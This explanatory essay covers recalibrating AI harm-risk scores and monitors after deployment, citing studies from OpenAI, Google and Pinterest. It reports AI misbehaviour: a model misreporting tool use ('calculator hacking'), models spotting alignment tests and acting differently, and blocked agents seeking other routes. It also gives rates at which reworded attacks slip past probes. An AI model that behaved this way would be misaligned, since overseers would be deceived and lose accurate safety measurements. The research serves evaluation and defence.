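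The case against the word is stronger for AI than for medicine in one respect, because developers replace models within months while human bodies stay much the same. But developers can also rerun an old version of a model, which hospitals cannot do with former patients. This lets them tell whether a score failed because the model changed or because its users did.

Someone who tests a score can therefore make a narrower claim that is still useful. For the invented agent score, they would report the model version, the company, the month, the judge and the number of harmful actions, along with the AUROC, the calibration intercept and slope, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate at 7 points. A second company could compare its own agents with those tested before deciding how much of the result to rely on.

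## From evaluation to deployment

A developer often has to decide before deployment whether to rely on a score. The test cases then come from another source, and they can differ from the cases seen in deployment in four ways.

The **mix of inputs** can change while the risk of each kind of input stays the same. Suppose 10% of test runs involve tools, and 1 in 1,000 of those runs is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the others. The overall rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. If half of deployment runs involve tools, the rate rises to about 5.1 in 10,000. A developer who knows the new mix can calculate the new rate from the test results by weighting each tool run by 5 (50% / 10%) and every other run by 0.56 (50% / 90%). If tool use is one of the score's items, the score needs no change, because it already gives tool runs a higher probability. Raising the intercept to match the higher overall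 rate would count the effect of tool use twice.

The **base rate** can change while the features of harmful and harmless cases stay the same. For example, a service might attract five times as many malicious users, who ask for the same things in the same words. The odds of harm then rise fivefold for every case, and a new intercept corrects the predicted probabilities. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't change.

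The **relation between predictors and harm** can change too. In the invented score for agents, an earlier refusal by the permission system adds two points. If the company installs a stricter system that refuses many harmless actions, a refusal becomes a much weaker sign of harm. None of the old cases occurred under the new system, so reweighting them can't show how much weaker the sign has become, and the developer needs new labelled cases.

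Finally, **the model may recognise a test** and behave differently. Suppose a model causes harm in 1 of 1,000 runs that it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99% of the tests, the developer will observe a rate of 1 in 100,000. Neither reweighting the tests nor fitting a new intercept to them can correct this underestimate.

Even for a change in the mix of inputs, reweighting works only under two conditions. Cases with the same recorded features must carry the same risk in both populations, and every kind of case in the deployment must also occur in the test. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines what happens when the first condition fails. The recorded features may omit a relevant fact because the text doesn't contain it, such as who the writer was, or because it was lost when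 a model turned the text into numbers.

Lin and colleagues reweighted GPT-4.1's results on competition mathematics problems to estimate its performance on altered versions. The estimates were too optimistic, especially where the alterations changed the logic of a problem and not just its numbers. They propose a worst-case allowance for facts missing from the reweighting, which grows with how well those facts could predict errors and how much they could differ between the populations. The user can't estimate either quantity from the data and has to choose plausible values, for example by hiding a known feature and measuring how much difference it makes. The developer of a compact score can at least reweight on many more features than the score uses.

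### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Another approach is to avoid artificial tests and start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
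3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour with an automated audit.
4. Label the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share with each label is the forecast for that behaviour after release.
5. After release, apply the same labelling to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including hate, sexual content and lying about tool results. GPT-5 Thinking labelled the responses. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so several categories were about as rare as the 1 in 10,000 used in the examples above.

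#### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test set of adversarial prompts, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods had results for nine categories over three releases, which gives 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation correct | Adversarial prompts correct |
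|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |

The simulation was clearly better for large changes, but part of its lead came from one category. The adversarial prompts for extremism had produced no unsafe responses from any model, so they predicted a tie each time, which accounts for three of their six misses. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7. For large changes across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time. A developer also can't know before release which changes will be large.

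#### Predicting the rate

A risk score needs the actual rate of the behaviour to set its intercept. In one study, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarises the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every release. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

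Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple forecast, but the results did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but only 3 of the other 9. The simulation also did better than forecasts from adversarial prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

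The team registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the second set. The first set did not significantly beat either alternative.

The worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only three. Still, the method could have alerted OpenAI to the behaviour before it first appeared, in GPT-5.1. When the team later ran its audit on a simulation of that release, it found calculator hacking.

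#### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Since these were the right inputs, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Comparing these results with those from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect of the inputs.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software generated responses differently from the production system, and they have since fixed the software. This is encouraging, but people probably used these successive models in similar ways, and a release that adds new tools could change the inputs much more.

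Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other things that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. In a test with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff, the team had a second language model invent the tools' responses. It gave this model the original run, a copy of the code, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model compared real and simulated runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When the second model did not have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

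#### What an outsider can do

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. In predicting which of two models would misbehave more, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For the categories that depend on it, the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the reasoning was hidden from the judge, though this difference could be due to chance.

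If each point in a score doubles the odds, a 2.44-fold error equals about 1.3 points. An auditor could therefore use public conversations to estimate a rough first intercept, but a cut-off based on it might be off by a point or two.

Neither source of conversations is enough to measure the rarest harms. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

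### How easily a model can recognise a test

The study also measured whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. For the first measure below, the team showed a finished run to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the run came from a test. The other two measures come from monitors that read the reasoning the model wrote during the run. The tests in the table are alignment tests, which look for scheming or reward hacking.

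| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model identifies the run as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning considers how the model is being overseen | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The 98.9–100% range also covers the ordinary mathematics and programming tests. The copy seemed to rely largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It identified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. On the other two measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

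Recognising a test when asked, noticing one unprompted and acting on it are different things. The large gap between the first two rows may mean that the model often doesn't consider whether it is being tested, or that it doesn't write down its suspicion. However, the monitors judged that reasoning about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

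The first row is a problem for a risk score even if recognition never changes the model's behaviour. If a classifier can separate tests from real conversations almost perfectly, hardly any test cases resemble real ones, so the second condition for reweighting fails and a few unusual test cases would receive very large weights. If the harmful cases came mostly from tests and the harmless ones from real use, the score could also learn to detect tests instead of harm, just as it could learn to detect paid testers.

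### From short prompts to long ones

Google encountered a change in the mix of inputs when it built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that worked on short prompts but failed on very long ones, in which a harmful request accompanied several repositories of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

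The failure came from how the probes combined information across tokens. A simple linear probe averages its scores for every token, so a harmful request that takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.01% of the average. An *attention probe* uses a weighted average that favours the tokens it has learned to treat as important, but hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh the request.

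Taking the highest score of any token avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts, which have more chances to produce one high score by accident. If each stretch of ten harmless tokens has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100 such stretches and a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. The chance rises to about 9% for a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which has 90,000 stretches.

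The team compared several solutions. One probe averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Another came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The team also trained an attention probe on long prompts and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the prompts directly.

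| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% |
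| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts gave the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms on long prompts, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The window probe came close, although no long prompts were used to train it or set its threshold, so the result also tested whether the threshold would transfer to long prompts. The two-stage check described earlier, in which Flash reads only the prompts with uncertain probe scores, made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large.

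Google now uses probes based on this work in its products, although the window probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of those spread over several messages. The team says its methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. It tested the probes only on users' inputs, not on the model's responses. Even on long prompts, the window probe has a likelihood ratio of about 79, so if 1 in 10,000 long prompts were an attack, fewer than 1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

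Building a compact score on SAE features would involve the same choice between an average and a maximum. An item such as "this feature is active anywhere in the conversation" could be true of few short conversations and almost all long ones. The builder should check how often harmless conversations of different lengths receive each item's points.

### Sampling cases after release

Once the model is in use, the developer can label real cases. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including any harmful cases. It is therefore better to sample risky cases more often, with known probabilities, and to weight each sampled case by the inverse of its probability of selection.

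Dobi and colleagues do this every day at Pinterest. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

weight = views × (risk score + ε)

where the small constant ε ensures that items with a very low score can still enter the sample. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. If the risk score gets worse, the weights keep the estimate correct on average, but it becomes less precise. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the interval around the estimate was 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score also backfires, because a violation with a low score then gets an enormous weight.

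When harm is rare, it remains hard to estimate how many harmful cases a score misses. In the earlier worked example, a score flagged 10,079 of a million cases, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose people label one in ten flagged cases and one in 1,000 of the rest, about 2,000 cases in total. They will find about eight harmful cases among the flagged ones. Each counts as ten, so they correctly estimate that the score caught about 80. But their sample has only a 2% chance of including any of the 20 missed cases. If it includes one, that case counts as 1,000. The estimate of missed cases is therefore right on average, but it will be zero in about 98% of samples. Varying the sampling rate smoothly with the score, as Pinterest does, helps if the missed cases tend to lie just below the cut-off.

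#### Adding automatic labels

Automatic labels are cheap, so a developer might have a judge label everything and use human labels to correct it. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two:

estimate = η × (judge's rate in the cases without human labels) + average of (human label − η × judge's label) in the cases with them

The second term removes the judge's bias, however good or bad the judge is. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and when η is 0 the judge has no influence.

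How much this helps depends on the judge's false positives. The judge from the earlier section on labels has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer using human labels alone needs about 40,000 random cases to reduce the standard error to half the true rate. With η at 1, the developer needs about 400,000, because the judge's false positives add more variance than its correct detections remove. With the best value of η, about 0.08, the developer needs only 7% fewer human labels than without the judge. If the specificity were 0.99999, the reduction would be 81%.

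*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into an alarm. A developer who ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the weeks were independent. The paper's monitor instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since release and an upper bound on the error rate before release, and raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

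In one experiment, a language model answered questions, and each step added one case with a true label and 15 without. The researchers made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at around step 500. A monitor that used only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger judge.

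The gain over true labels alone was modest, and the errors in this experiment were far more common than rare harm. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is high for a system that might take a model out of service. An average since release also responds more slowly the longer a model has been deployed. If the same change had occurred at step 2,000 instead of 200, the average would have taken 800 steps to pass the tolerated level instead of 80. A developer could restart the average periodically, but each restart would use up a share of the allowed false-alarm probability.

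### When to recalibrate, refit or retire a score

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not how to respond. The developer should first check the labels, because a new version of the judge can make harm appear to rise or fall. When the team at Pinterest sees a suspicious rise, it labels the same items again and has specialists check those that most influence the estimate.

If the labels hold up, the next step is to compare observed with predicted harm at each point total. The pattern suggests a response.

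| Observed harm compared with the predictions | Likely change | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More harm overall, but as predicted at each total | Mix of inputs | Keep the score and plan for more flags |
| Odds too high or too low by the same factor at each total | Base rate | New intercept |
| High totals less harmful than predicted, and low totals more | All items weaker | Refit the intercept and slope |
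| Wrong mainly for cases with one particular item | Relation between that item and harm | Refit or replace the item |
| No cut-off is better than acting on nothing, or a simpler rule does as well | Score no longer useful | Retire it |

Estimating a rough intercept takes only about 25 harmful cases, but choosing a replacement item may take a hundred or more. Collecting that many could take longer than the model stays in service. The developer would then have to choose between an outdated score and one fitted to too few cases. Removing the broken item and updating only the intercept may be the safest temporary solution.

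Some changes justify withdrawing a score before anyone has counted new harm, such as a new model that hides the reasoning one of the items depends on, a retrained SAE with no counterpart for one of the features, or a new definition of the outcome. Developers should write down these rules and the threshold for an alarm before release. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain each bad month as an exception.

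When Pinterest replaces the risk score that guides its sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that both lead to the same estimate within the margin of error. The developer of a harm score could do the same before switching, and also read the cases where the two versions disagree.

### How acting on a score changes the evidence

All of this assumes that the developer can see what happens after a high score. But if the system blocks an action, nobody learns whether that action would have done harm.

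At a company where the invented score for agents gives correct probabilities, it predicts 302 unauthorised actions in a million, of which 100 have seven or nine points. The developer blocks every action with seven or more points and records the blocked actions as harmless. Only 202 unauthorised actions then appear in the data, none with seven or more points, so the score seems to overstate the risk by half. If the developer refits the score to these data, the most informative items will lose points, and the new version may allow the actions that the old one correctly blocked.

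Leaving out the blocked actions is better but still misleading. The AUROC is 0.74 among the remaining actions, compared with 0.82 among all actions, because the blocked actions were the easiest to classify. A developer might conclude that the score had deteriorated even though it was working as intended.

One solution is to count the attempt itself as the outcome. Reviewers can often judge whether an agent had permission to delete a folder even if the system stopped the deletion. They should not see the score beforehand, or their labels may just repeat it. When the outcome depends on what happens next, the developer can let the agent continue in a simulation. For minor and reversible actions, the system could let through a random 5% of those it would normally block, and the developer could count each one 20 times to represent the full set.

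Blocked users may also rephrase their requests until they get an answer, and blocked agents may look for another route to the same goal. More of the harm then occurs in cases with low totals, so using the score changes the relation between its predictors and harm. A new intercept would not help for long, because the items that users have learned to avoid no longer identify the harmful cases.

Pinterest reduces these problems by separating measurement from enforcement. The models that enforce its rules influence which items enter the sample but do not label those items, and Pinterest never uses the labels to remove items. The estimate therefore stays comparable when enforcement thresholds change. However, it covers only what people still see. If the share of harmful views falls after a new filter starts, the filter may have worked, or people may have posted fewer harmful items that month.

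A developer can tell these apart with a randomised comparison in which the filter blocks cases in one group and only records its scores in the other. This is hard to justify when the harm is serious, because people in the second group would be exposed to it. Replaying old conversations avoids this exposure, because no user receives the new responses. But if a filter was already active during those conversations, the ones it cut short are incomplete, and those were the most likely to become harmful.
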